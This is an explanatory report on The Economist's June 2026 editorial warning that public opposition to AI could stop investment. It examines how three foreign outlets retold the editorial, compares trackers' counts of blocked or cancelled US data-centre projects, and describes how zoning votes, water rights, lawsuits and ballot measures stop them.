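# The Economist's June 2026 warning that opposition to AI could stop investment and projects

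## What did The Economist warn of, and how was it reported?

The Economist's *The AI backlash is only getting started* (2026) is an editorial about public opposition to artificial intelligence. The British weekly published it on 25 June 2026 with the subtitle "Here is how to deal with it", and it came first in the issue dated 27 June (The Economist, 2026). Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* described the issue's cover as showing a robot with a spear through its head.

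The Economist warned that many people in Western countries dislike AI, and that their protests have already stopped the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. It said this opposition was likely to grow. It argued that if the opposition stops investment or pushes governments into heavy regulation, the West will miss out on much of what AI could bring and may lose its lead over China. It therefore recommended that governments respond to the discontent in small steps.

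Most readers outside the English-speaking world learned of this argument through other publications. Stenlund (2026) summarised it for the Swedish business site Realtid on 26 June in *AI-kritiken växer i styrka* ("Criticism of AI is growing stronger"). ZN.UA's *Бунт проти технологій* ("Revolt against technology") appeared the same day on the website of the Ukrainian weekly Zerkalo Nedeli. Freiman (2026) covered it on 30 June for MigNews, a Russian-language Israeli site, under a headline meaning "The Economist: large-scale resistance to AI is only beginning in the world". The account of the leader here is based on these three reports and The Economist's podcast notice, not the leader's text.

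### What a leader is

A leader, in British usage, is an editorial, an article that gives a newspaper's own opinion. The Economist's leaders are unsigned. The Economist has explained that anonymity lets many writers speak with a collective voice, and that staff debate the leaders in weekly meetings open to all editorial staff. *Method to the madness*, a set of notes on writing leaders, says that "if pieces are stories, leaders are arguments." According to the notes, a leader is meant to tell readers what is important, sharpen their arguments and occasionally change their minds.

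The warning is neither a study that someone else could repeat nor, strictly, a forecast that could turn out wrong. None of the three reports mentions a date, a probability or an amount of investment at risk, and "investment could fail to appear" is compatible with nearly any outcome. Readers can still check the facts that The Economist cited, the links it drew between them, and the direction events have taken since June.

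James Wilson founded The Economist in 1843 to campaign against tariffs on imported grain, and it has generally favoured free markets and deregulation since. It is therefore likely to oppose blocking private investment. That is a reason to look for support for its argument elsewhere, but not to dismiss it.

### Data centres, and who pays for them

A data centre houses computers and the storage, network equipment, cooling and power supply they need. Companies that make AI models use data centres to train the models, which takes an enormous amount of calculation over weeks or months, and then to run them whenever someone asks a question.

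The industry measures these buildings more often by the power they draw than by their floor space. The biggest are measured in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Protesterna mot datacenter växer* ("Protests against data centres are growing"; Stenlund, 2026) summarised a business article that The Economist published on 23 June, two days before the leader. According to that summary, analysts think a single future AI system could need several gigawatts, and the US Department of Energy estimates that the AI sector alone may need another 50 gigawatts of generation by 2030.

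Hyperscalers, the largest owners of computing capacity, pay for much of this. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Their capital expenditure is what they spend on assets that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, put 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for America's biggest technology companies, or about 2% of US GDP, and almost $1 trillion for companies and governments worldwide. Stenlund's article on the protests gives an estimate of about $3 trillion worldwide for 2026 to 2030. That averages $600 billion a year, far below Carnegie's worldwide figure for 2026, so either the two estimates cover different things or the five-year one is already too low.

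The company that builds a data centre is often not the one that will use it. Lim (2026), in *AI backlash*, wrote about a site about 30 kilometres from her home in Michigan, where Governor Gretchen Whitmer attended the ground-breaking on 1 June with the chief executives of three companies. Related Digital, a property developer, is building the centre for Oracle, which sells computing capacity, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Such developers commonly borrow against the rent a tenant has promised. Residents at a planning meeting may therefore be arguing with a property company backed by lenders, rather than with the AI company whose product they know.

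Before construction starts, a developer usually needs agreement from three directions:

- The local government has to allow the use of the land, which can mean rezoning farmland or granting a special permit.
- The electricity company or grid operator has to agree to a connection, and a large site may need new power lines and a substation.
- If the cooling system uses much water, a utility has to supply it, or a public agency has to let the developer draw it.

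Opponents can contest any of these. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) described disputes over data centers as land-use fights that have become a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life.

The pipeline is the stock of projects that companies have announced or planned but not finished, and local opposition acts mainly on it. When a county refuses a data centre, the developer has not yet spent most of the money. Capital expenditure falls a year or more later, or not at all if the developer finds another county. A large sum in stopped projects therefore doesn't mean an equal fall in investment, and a reader who assumes it does will make too much or too little of the warning.

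### The argument in steps

Put together from the reports, The Economist's reasoning goes like this:

1. AI is unpopular in the West and increasingly a political matter. The Economist's *Voters are turning on AI*, a podcast episode that appears to be the leader read aloud, has a notice that describes the backlash as "spreading across the West".
2. Opposition already has effects. Protesters have stopped data centres worth nearly $100 billion.
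3. It will grow as the technology does. In the version by ZN.UA, AI is still a minor issue in national elections because it has not yet caused mass layoffs, and experts expect a populist eruption once automation starts to push people out of work.
4. Giving in to it would be expensive. Stopped investment or excessive regulation would put at risk higher productivity, faster growth, new medicines, and better education and public services.
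5. The cost would be strategic as well. If America or Europe slows down while China goes on investing, the West could lose its technological and military lead.
6. Governments should therefore proceed gradually, with four priorities: spread the economic gains to more people, set clear rules against concrete dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, improve the statistics on AI's effects, and use AI to make the public sector work better.

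The first two steps are claims about the present that anyone with the right records can check. The third predicts what will happen if there are large-scale job losses, so it can't be tested unless they occur. Opposition had already become strong enough to stop projects without such losses, which suggests that something other than layoffs was driving it, at least up to June.

The argument is probably weakest between its second and fourth steps. The nearly $100 billion in stopped projects reflects local refusals, and a whole country would lose growth and medicines only if these added up to a real shortage of computing capacity. But developers can move, or they can win consent on other terms, for instance by paying for their own power supply. The Economist's argument requires opposition to reduce total capacity, not merely move it or make it more expensive.

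*Build the cloud here, or China will there* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner on 9 June, had already argued more bluntly that Americans will go on needing these services, so blocking data centres at home hands the advantage to China. The Economist's recommendations differ, since its second priority is a form of regulation and in the first it concedes that the gains from AI have so far gone to too few people. In its podcast notice, The Economist singled out the first priority, telling governments to share the benefits "as widely as possible".

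### Three versions of the facts

The three reports overlap less than one would expect of summaries of the same short article.

| | Stenlund (Sweden) | ZN.UA (Ukraine) | Freiman (Israel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects stopped | Nearly $100 billion, in the US | Nearly $100 billion, in various regions of the world | Large projects disrupted, no sum |
| Ban AI in most industries | About 40% of American voters | About 40% of voters in Western countries | Some voters want strict limits, no share |
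| Rank as an election issue | Not given | 29th of 39 in the US | Not given |
| Political money | Not mentioned | Large donors spend tens of millions of dollars to promote restrictions | Not mentioned |
| Samsung pay dispute | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reasons for opposition | Jobs, safety, environment | Mainly use of electricity and water | Jobs, environment, risks to humanity's existence |
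| Cost of slowing down | Growth, medicines, public services, the lead over China | Not mentioned | Growth, medicine, education |
| Four priorities | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

The Swedish version is almost certainly right about the stopped projects. The Economist's business article of 23 June was about America, and Stenlund's summary of it gave about $85 billion of projects abandoned over three years, which is close enough to "nearly $100 billion" to suggest a similar count. The Ukrainian wording turns a national figure into a global one, which changes its meaning considerably. A worldwide total would suggest that developers are running out of places to build, but an American total leaves open whether a developer who fails in Ohio could build in Spain. ZN.UA also described the projects inconsistently. It wrote in the text that communities were blocking them through protests and lawsuits,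 but in the page's short description that construction was "under threat", which means the projects may still go ahead.

Protests do span several countries, so the Ukrainian phrase has some basis. Khanna (2026), in *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, reported that more than 100 groups began two days of demonstrations across 15 European countries on 6 November, and that residents had also pushed back in Chile and parts of India. This does not show that any of the $100 billion relates to Europe or India.

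Something similar seems to have happened to the 40% figure. The leader was about the West, but its polling was apparently American, and the two were merged in the retelling. The election ranking is American even in the Ukrainian report, and the same issue of the magazine contained an article titled "Democrats and Republicans agree: AI is scary". A reader in Kyiv or Berlin would take the Ukrainian sentence to mean that two in five voters around them want a ban, but none of the three reports mentions a European poll.

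The line under the Ukrainian headline goes further, stating that almost 40% of Western voters want a complete ban on "new technologies" and that this forces politicians to block projects worth billions. It widens the ban from AI in most industries to new technology in general, and presents a poll result as the cause of planning decisions. InternetUA's *Бунт проти технологій* (2026) reposted the text a day later with that line in bold and named ZN.UA as its source, so its readers were two steps removed from The Economist's leader.

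Leaving out AI's rank of 29th out of 39 issues also changes the picture. The rank measures salience, or how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, whichever side they take. It suggests that many people have strong views about AI but few yet vote on it. Stenlund's statement that AI has become an ever hotter political question makes it sound like a top issue if the rank is left out. AI can become a hotter question while still ranking low, but The Economist's prediction depends on more people voting on it.

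The reports also disagree on why people object. If electricity and water are the main reason, as in the Ukrainian account, companies can respond by running their own generators and using cooling that needs less water. Stenlund wrote that the protests express a distrust of the technology that goes beyond local environmental questions, and Freiman listed risks to human existence among the fears, neither of which a developer can resolve at a planning meeting.

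The Ukrainian version says that large donors are paying for restrictions on AI, which reverses the main direction of the spending. Brookings reported that technology leaders were putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs (committees that may raise and spend without limit on American elections), while employee-led groups with far smaller budgets pressed for stronger oversight. The best-known contest was for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where the industry spent money to oppose Alex Bores, a state legislator who favours regulating AI. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* suggested that the attack might be backfiring, because Bores could now present himself as the victim of "a small group of AI oligarchs".

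Only the Swedish report includes the Samsung dispute, in which employees in South Korea demanded higher pay after the company's profits from AI-related chips rose sharply. Stenlund introduced it as a similar conflict in another country, but it is not very similar, because the Samsung workers wanted a larger share of the gains from the AI boom and were not trying to stop it. The case supports The Economist's first priority, sharing the gains more widely, much better than it supports the claim that opposition to AI is spreading.

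Stenlund's and Freiman's accounts differ less on the remedies. Both list better statistics on AI's effects, but Freiman adds a fight against myths about technology, which implies that part of the opposition rests on error. She also presented the editorial's main idea as a psychological claim that people stop fearing a new technology once they see it benefit them in daily life.

Realtid's article also differs from The Economist's in emphasis. The Economist's title is about the backlash, and its subtitle is about how to handle it. Realtid's headline links the growing criticism to large projects being stopped, and the first sentence of its article begins with investment that may not come. The Economist's argument includes that risk as a consequence, but Stenlund made it the main point, perhaps because two days earlier he had written up the business article, whose title in The Economist was about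 the danger to the AI boom.

The change of emphasis alters what would count as the warning coming true. The Economist's title makes a political claim, which can be checked against votes, laws and polls. Realtid's opening is about the economy, so the relevant evidence is capital expenditure and finished buildings. Opposition could keep growing while companies spend more every quarter, which would support the title but contradict Realtid's first sentence. Investment could also fall because credit became expensive or transformers ran short, and Realtid's sentence would then seem correct even though the protesters had little to do with the fall.

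## How many projects has opposition stopped?

The Economist's figure of "nearly $100 billion" was about right, or too low, for the announced value of the American data centres that developers had abandoned by June 2026. No published report on the editorial names a source for the figure. Estimates also vary greatly depending on who counts, and one organisation's total for the same three months of 2026 is twice another's.

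Newspapers mostly quote three trackers, which are organisations that count disputed data-centre projects. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients assess political risks to large data centres. Heatmap Pro is the market-intelligence service of Heatmap, an American news site on energy and climate. Relae, called Carbon Direct until the second half of 2026, advises companies, including Microsoft, on energy and climate.

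All three trackers sell information or advice about the risk they measure, which gives them a reason to present it as large. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*, for example, cost $2,500. This incentive is a reason to trust their counts of named projects more than their dollar totals, because anyone can check the counts against planning minutes and local newspapers.

### What counts as stopped

One set of rules is in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, its first report, on disputes up to March 2025:

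- A project is blocked if local authorities refuse it a permit, or if the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition.
- It is delayed if the dispute has upset its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.
- If a developer revives a blocked project, it becomes a delayed one.
- If a developer withdraws a project and proposes a similar one nearby, the two count as separate projects.

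Only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked, and the other $46 billion was delayed. The delayed projects were in different situations. One in Santa Clara, California, lost five months before the city council approved it. Another in Powhatan County, Virginia, had already won approval by three votes to two, but was still counted as delayed while opponents looked for other ways to stop it. Describing the whole $64 billion as stopped would overstate the amount more than threefold.

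Heatmap Pro's headline numbers cover only cancellations. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) describes the method as a continuous nationwide survey of public officials, regulatory filings and local media.

Relae's list falls between the two. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) lists 46 projects between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Developers withdrew 20 of them before a vote, and 14 stalled, for example because of a moratorium (a temporary legal halt on approvals) or a court order. Local governments formally refused seven and changed their zoning rules to ban three. Developers withdrew another three and brought them back modified. These figures add up to 47, one more than the stated total. Projects on the list can still go ahead. Amazon's cloud business left one in Tucson, Arizona, at the city stage, but the project then advanced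 under the county's authority.

Relae also has the narrowest scope. It includes only projects that a large technology or AI company announced or that public documents describe as serving AI. If the developer disclosed a project's load, that load must be at least 100 megawatts.

### How the trackers establish the cause

A developer can give up a site because residents objected, the power company could not connect it, or a lender lost interest, and often several of these happen at once. Data Center Watch warned in its first report that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". Its staff work from local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements.

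Relae has the strictest published test. According to Gutierrez, it counts a project only if opposition was a primary or substantial cause, and it leaves out projects that failed for lack of a grid connection or financing, even if residents were also fighting them. But the researchers kept a project in if the developer gave a business reason and they judged that organised opposition had been decisive. Heatmap's October total covers projects that developers cancelled "after sustained local opposition", which, read literally, means only that the opposition came first.

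Withdrawals are the hardest to classify. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, that Natelli Investments gave up. The company cited delays from changes to the zoning rules, but residents had also been protesting, signing petitions and speaking at public meetings. Whether opposition caused this withdrawal depends on why the rules changed and what the company would have done without the protests.

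The cause of a council's refusal is much easier to establish, since there is a vote and usually a record of the reasons. Such cases have become more common. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that Relae's 16 stopped projects for July to September 2026 were seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals. Local governments therefore stopped 11 of the 16, compared with ten of the 46 on the earlier list. The cause is probably clearer in the newest counts than in the old ones.

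### Where the dollar values come from

Most of the values are what developers announced for a finished campus, which may take many years and several phases to build. There is no standard for what these figures include. Gutierrez noted that they may or may not cover the land, the on-site power supply and the computers.

Heatmap estimated that only about 60% of projects disclose the size of the investment, and that disclosure is rarer at the early stage, when projects are most likely to fail. Data Center Watch's first report gave no value for three of the 16 projects, so they added nothing to the total. The $79 million it gave for the Santa Clara project was the price of the property, not the cost of building a data centre on it.

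Relae fills some of the gaps with estimates. Its researchers used the disclosed sum where there was one, and the midpoint where a developer gave a range. Otherwise they multiplied the power capacity by $12 million per megawatt or, if the capacity was unknown, the floor area by $1,750 per square foot. Eleven projects still had no value. Data Center Watch listed the investment in Amazon's plan for Warrenton, Virginia, as undisclosed, so it counted as zero. Relae's method gives $385 million for the plan's 220,000 square feet.

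Some choices affect the total far more than that. A project in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, combined a data centre with a very large gas power station. Relae used the $8.85 billion announced for the full scheme, but valuing only the 300 megawatts of the initial phase at the usual rate would have given $3.6 billion. Gutierrez made judgements like this to reach a range of $137 billion to $172 billion for the 46 projects. The same report's summary gives "more than US$170 billion", which presents a figure near the top of the range as a minimum.

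### The totals so far

Data Center Watch's numbers come from several publications, some of which disagree. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025 covered 20 proposals in 11 states. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives both $152 billion and "at least $156 billion" for all of 2025, on the same page. The higher figure spread more widely, and Fortune (2026) reported it in May along with a count of 48 projects. The 2026 figures are from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's annual counts of cancellations appear in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

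| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2023 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
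| TechSpot, for Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Gizmodo, for Heatmap Pro | 2023 | Cancelled | 2 | – |
| Gizmodo, for Heatmap Pro | 2024 | Cancelled | 6 | – |
| Gizmodo, for Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | – |
| Heatmap Pro | January to March 2026 | Cancelled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | – | At least $260 billion |
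| Gutierrez, for Relae | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | Cancelled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| McLaren, for Relae | July to September 2026 | Denied, banned or withdrawn | 16 | $64 billion |

The rows can't simply be added up because their periods overlap. The 2025 total includes the second-quarter figure, and it also covers the first quarter, which is part of the first report's period. The two $64 billion figures are unrelated.

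The most useful comparison is between Data Center Watch's figures for the spring quarters of 2025 and 2026. The number of affected projects more than doubled, from 20 to 45, while their total value fell by almost a third, from $98 billion to $68 billion, as the average project shrank from $4.9 billion to $1.5 billion. A newspaper could accurately have reported that opposition had risen or fallen, depending on which measure it used.

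Fortune reported in its headline on Rogelberg's article that setbacks in the first quarter of 2026 had already exceeded those in all of 2025. That was true by number of projects, 75 against 48, but not by value. Data Center Watch itself wrote more carefully that the quarter roughly matched the scale of the previous year.

### How one project can change a total

Data Center Watch's first report names each project, so it is possible to see what a single large one does. The biggest of the six blocked projects was a $14 billion campus that a developer called Tract planned near Goodyear and Buckeye, two cities outside Phoenix, Arizona. Five of the six fell in 2024. Sorted by the quarter in which the developer withdrew or the town changed its rules, they look like this:

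| Quarter of 2024 | Projects blocked | Announced value | Value without Tract |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 2 | $15.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| July to September | 1 | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| October to December | 2 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

Opposition seems to have peaked in spring and then almost disappeared if Tract is included, but the last quarter of the year was the worst for developers if it is excluded. The number of projects changes little either way.

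In August 2024, a few months after withdrawing, Tract announced a similar project in the same area, near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Under its rules, Data Center Watch still counts the original $14 billion as blocked and treats the new campus as a separate project. If Tract builds the new campus, the region will have lost some time and perhaps no investment, but the total will still include the $14 billion. If residents hold up the new campus too, and it is worth about as much, the total will include $28 billion for one company's plan to build one campus. Gutierrez counted the withdrawal and left out the later project, which avoids double counting but still records $14 billion as lost.

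Delayed projects can be counted more than once. The Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion pair of developments in Prince William County, Virginia, made up more than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects in the first report. Opponents had filed at least three lawsuits, which can last for years. If a tracker lists every project in dispute during a quarter, the Digital Gateway appears in each quarter until the dispute ends, and adding two of those quarters would count $49.4 billion for one site. A tracker that lists only new disputes would count it once. The definitions in the first report don't make clear which method it used. TechSpot compared the 45 projects in the second quarter of 2026 with the developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that quarter, which suggests that the recent totals contain only new cases. If so, the two quarters of 2026 can be added, giving about 120 projects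 and $198 billion.

### Why Heatmap's October total is so high

Heatmap's $260 billion figure covers January to September 2026. It is far higher than any Heatmap published in the spring, partly because of new cases. About $130 billion of it dates from July to September, after The Economist's leader appeared.

This leaves about $130 billion for January to June, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. Heatmap Pro put the first quarter at $41.7 billion, and in May its running total of cancelled projects was just over $85 billion. Even if all of those cancellations had happened in 2026, developers would have had to cancel another $45 billion of projects between the May count and the end of June.

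More likely, Heatmap now puts higher values on many of the same projects. Heatmap described the October investment figures as previously unpublished and larger than other estimates, and said that they came from a new survey of public records and financial information. A comparison with Data Center Watch's figures also suggests higher values. Blocked projects made up 28% of the value in Data Center Watch's first report. Heatmap's old figure for the first quarter of 2026 equals a similar share, 32%, of Data Center Watch's total for that quarter, but its new figure for the first half of the year equals about 66%. The increase probably reflects both higher values and a larger share of disputes ending in cancellation, but we can't tell from the totals alone how much each contributes.

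Heatmap does not appear to have widened its definition. The $260 billion still covers canceled projects and leaves out at least some that state moratoriums have stalled. Heatmap considers the figure an undercount because so many developers do not disclose their projects' value.

Relae's figure for July to September is $64 billion, half of Heatmap's for the same months. Relae counts only well-documented AI projects, which must account for part of the gap, and differences in how the two value projects may account for the rest. Opposition stopped somewhere between $64 billion and $130 billion of investment in that quarter, and possibly more.

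Heatmap also compared its $260 billion total with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026, and concluded that opposition might be taking "a meaningful bite" out of the boom. But the first figure can't be subtracted from the second, because it covers several years of planned spending by many developers, large and small, and the second covers only one year of spending by a few companies.

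In November, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) made an error in the other direction, giving Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million. The figure must be $271 billion, since a single quarter accounted for $64 billion. That total also fits Relae's earlier work. Adding $64 billion to the range of $137 billion to $172 billion gives $201 billion to $236 billion. The remaining $35 billion to $70 billion could plausibly come from the weeks between mid-May and July and from later revisions.

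### Where the "nearly $100 billion" may have come from

The Economist's figure could come from either of two published totals, but Heatmap Pro's running total fits the description better. The Economist's earlier business article reported $85 billion of abandoned projects, which matches Heatmap's May total. Both count projects that developers gave up rather than ones that were merely delayed. The three-year period fits too, because Heatmap's annual counts go back to 2023. For the leader, The Economist may have used a newer total or rounded up.

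Data Center Watch's figure of $98 billion matches The Economist's number better. It was a year old by June 2026, but Fortune was still reporting it that January. The figure covers one quarter and includes delayed projects, so if The Economist used it, the leader was wrong to describe the projects as stopped.

Heatmap is the more likely source, given the business article, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm it. Different sets of projects could easily add up to nearly $100 billion by coincidence. Gizmodo reported that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of power. At Relae's $12 million per megawatt, that comes to about $56 billion. Adding Heatmap's $41.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 gives $98 billion, the same as Data Center Watch's figure for different projects in a different period.

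The other totals don't fit. Data Center Watch's totals of $156 billion for 2025 and $130 billion for early 2026 are too high, and Gutierrez's report came out on 1 July, after the leader was published.

If The Economist did rely on Heatmap, Heatmap's later data make the magazine's figure look low. At the October values, the projects that developers cancelled in the first half of 2026 were worth about $130 billion, and any cancellations from the three previous years would add to that.

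### What is firm and what is not

The rise in disputes is well established. Data Center Watch's count for the second quarter more than doubled in a year, and Johnson reported that Relae's count for the third quarter rose from seven to 16. Heatmap counted six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025, 21 of them in the second half of the year, and another 20 in the first three months of 2026. *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), by the data-centre research firm Uptime Intelligence, identified four cancellations in the first six weeks of 2026 and another four projects that were unlikely to go ahead.

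The agreement between trackers is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw on one another. Gutierrez used both Data Center Watch and Heatmap to find cases, and repeated Heatmap's increase from six to 25. Fortune and Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* also gave those two numbers, directly after Data Center Watch's 48 projects. The increase reported in all three places may therefore come from a single count.

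Data Center Watch's count fell from 75 projects to 45 between the first and second quarters of 2026. Some of the longer-term increase must also reflect companies proposing more data centres, as Gizmodo pointed out. Heatmap's researchers answered that cancellations had quadrupled in a year when data centres' electricity use grew by about 22%. This is a poor comparison, because electricity use depends on the centres already running, not on how many companies want to build. There is better evidence in how often opponents win, which seems to be increasing. In January, Heatmap's review suggested that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition are cancelled. By October, Heatmap put the share at about half for projects that had met opposition in 2026.

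Data Center Watch also counts opposition groups, and found 142 in March 2025. According to Rogelberg, there were 396 at the end of that year and 833 by the end of March 2026. TechSpot reported 843 for the second quarter, in every state except Hawaii. The number has clearly grown, but the jump from 396 to 833 in three months is harder to interpret. Data Center Watch's first report covered only 28 states, and it counts anything from a few neighbours with an online petition to a chapter of a national organisation, including groups whose main concern is a new power plant. More recently it has found more state and national organisations joining in. The count is therefore a better measure of how widely opposition has spread than of how many people take part. Like dollar totals, signature totals can depend heavily on a single large case. One petition against a project in Tennessee collected more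 than 500,000 signatures, over a third of all those that Data Center Watch recorded in the second quarter of 2026.

The dollar totals are reliable only as a rough indication of scale. They run to tens or hundreds of billions, a small part of the roughly $3 trillion in American projects that Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists as due to start between 2026 and 2030. The totals also measure planned investment rather than losses. In the cases that Uptime Intelligence examined, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure.

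Many of these plans would never have been built anyway. Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10% of the projects then under way to be completed. Others continue elsewhere. Professor Aldrich of Northeastern University argued that developers who face organised resistance relocate instead of giving up. Tract did this, but one company's behaviour doesn't establish how common it is.

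Both points suggest that the totals exaggerate the effect of opposition. But the totals also miss some of it, because no tracker can count a data centre that a company never proposed. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, described local governments that had adopted restrictions before any developer applied. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium in August without having received a proposal. If a developer chose another town or state because of that vote, no project was cancelled and none of the totals include the decision.

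## How does local opposition stop or delay a data centre?

When local opponents stop a data centre, they usually do so before construction begins, while the developer still needs a vote or permit from officials who answer to them. Later defeats are rarer and cost the developer more. The largest so far came in the Virginia courts, after a county had approved the project.

### Land and zoning

Before buying a whole site, developers usually sign contracts with landowners that take effect only if the local government allows a data centre there. If it refuses, the developer loses time and the money it spent on option fees, engineers and lawyers.

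The main hurdle is rezoning. Before a data centre can be built on farmland, the county may have to change its comprehensive plan, a long-term map of what may be built where, and then rezone the individual plots. Elected officials vote on both changes after public hearings, so opponents know when to attend and whom to persuade.

Some developers withdraw when they expect to lose. Deltona Corporation wanted to rezone 798 acres in Citrus County, Florida, and asked the county commissioners to postpone a vote set for 14 July 2026. They refused, and Deltona withdrew on 23 June (Oladimeji, 2026, *Developer withdraws Proposed Data Center Project in Citrus County, Florida*). Withdrawing can avoid the wait that many zoning codes impose on rejected applicants before they can try again. In Okeechobee County, the commission itself ended plans for a 205-acre campus in April, and the state withdrew its funding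 (WUWF, 2026, *Scrapped data center in Okeechobee County mirrors rising opposition to data centers*).

Project Jarvis, also in Florida and officially called Sentinel Grove Technology Park, is harder to classify. Timberline Real Estate Partners proposed up to 15 million square feet of buildings on 1,218 acres in St. Lucie County. Local officials recommended against the comprehensive plan changes the project needed. Governor Ron DeSantis then proposed legislation to make it easier for local governments to block large data centres, according to WPTV's *Developer of St. Lucie County data center project may withdraw plan*. The developer withdrew its application on 26 February 2026.

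Data Center Map, an industry directory, attributes the withdrawal to the proposed regulations, while Baxtel's *Sentinel Grove Technology Park* also mentions pushback from residents. The two causes are hard to separate because the bill addressed complaints like theirs. The project may still go ahead. Hoodline's *Mega Data Farm Outside Fort Pierce Slams Brakes as AI Crackdown Looms* (2026) reported in March that the developer wanted to see what the legislature passed before deciding whether to proceed. The unsigned tracking site floridadc.pages.dev (2026) put the planned investment at $13.5 billion and reported that a company connected with the project still held the land in April.

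### Water and power

Residents usually have more chance to intervene over a project's water supply than over its grid connection, because moving water from one use to another can require a public procedure. The developer of Stratos, in Box Elder County, Utah, planned a site nearly three times the size of Manhattan and wanted to transfer 1,900 acre-feet of water (about 2.3 billion litres) from a ranch. Many residents paid a $15 fee to lodge an objection. Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026) reported that the developer had cut the plan in half by June 2026. Half the original site would still be larger than Manhattan.

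Grid connections depend more on engineering than on public votes. In Tonawanda, New York, hundreds of residents attended a meeting in June 2026 about a 300-megawatt project, but a backlog at the state's grid operator had put the application on hold, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). The developer called the delay temporary.

### The lawsuit near Manassas

The Prince William Digital Gateway had already passed the stages at which most projects fail. QTS, owned by the investment company Blackstone, and Compass Datacenters planned 37 data centres on 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia, the site of two major American Civil War battles. The campus would have needed three gigawatts of power. Developers expected private investment of $40 billion to $50 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's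 Largest Data Center Campus* (2026). That was about twice the value Data Center Watch had given the project.

The county began changing its comprehensive plan in July 2021 and adopted the change in November 2022. The Board of County Supervisors approved the rezoning in December 2023, after a hearing of about 27 hours. A homeowners' association and the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, had lawyers ready to challenge it.

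They won because the county had not advertised the hearing as state law required, with newspaper notices in two consecutive weeks, at least six days apart. The county's own attorney had warned the board in a November 2023 memo that a court might invalidate the vote for this reason. A circuit judge did so in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on 31 March 2026, according to Potomac Local (2026).

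The developers lost in court because of the notices, but that alone did not end the project, since the county could in principle have advertised properly and voted again. By then the politics had changed. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board and supported the project, had survived a recall petition but lost her party's primary to Deshundra Jefferson. In April 2026 the board voted unanimously not to appeal, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *A Win for Historic Manassas Battlefield and Nearby Residents*. Compass left the same month, citing public opposition and lawmakers' hesitation over tax breaks, according to The Real Deal's *Brookfield affiliate abandons Virginia data center over administrative snafu* (2026). QTS continued alone until 2 July, when it withdrew its appeal and terminated the project.

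The lawsuit stopped the plan over a newspaper notice, but the plaintiffs came from the opposition, which had also produced a county government that no longer wanted to defend the plan. The land keeps its rural zoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus*.

The failure did more damage than a refusal in 2021 would have done. The companies lost five years, and the county spent more than $1.7 million on the lawsuits. More than a hundred landowners had agreed to sell in 2022, and those on the rezoned land paid higher property taxes while they waited for sales that never happened. Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026) reported that QTS pointed to a $5 billion investment elsewhere in the state. QTS is still building in Virginia, but that investment is too small to replace a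 campus of this size.

### Removing officials and voting on projects

Voters can also replace the local officials who decide on a project. In Festus, Missouri, they removed council members in April 2026 in a dispute over a data centre. New members can refuse permits that a project still needs, but a completed rezoning or a signed development agreement normally remains valid after an election. In Prince William County, the change of leadership did not reverse the 2023 approval. It became decisive only after the courts had struck down the approval and the county had to choose whether to continue the legal fight.

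A ballot measure avoids this problem because voters decide the rule directly. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quoted CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November 2026. Opponents of data centres won almost everywhere. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported that the industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota. More than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions rather than elected officials.

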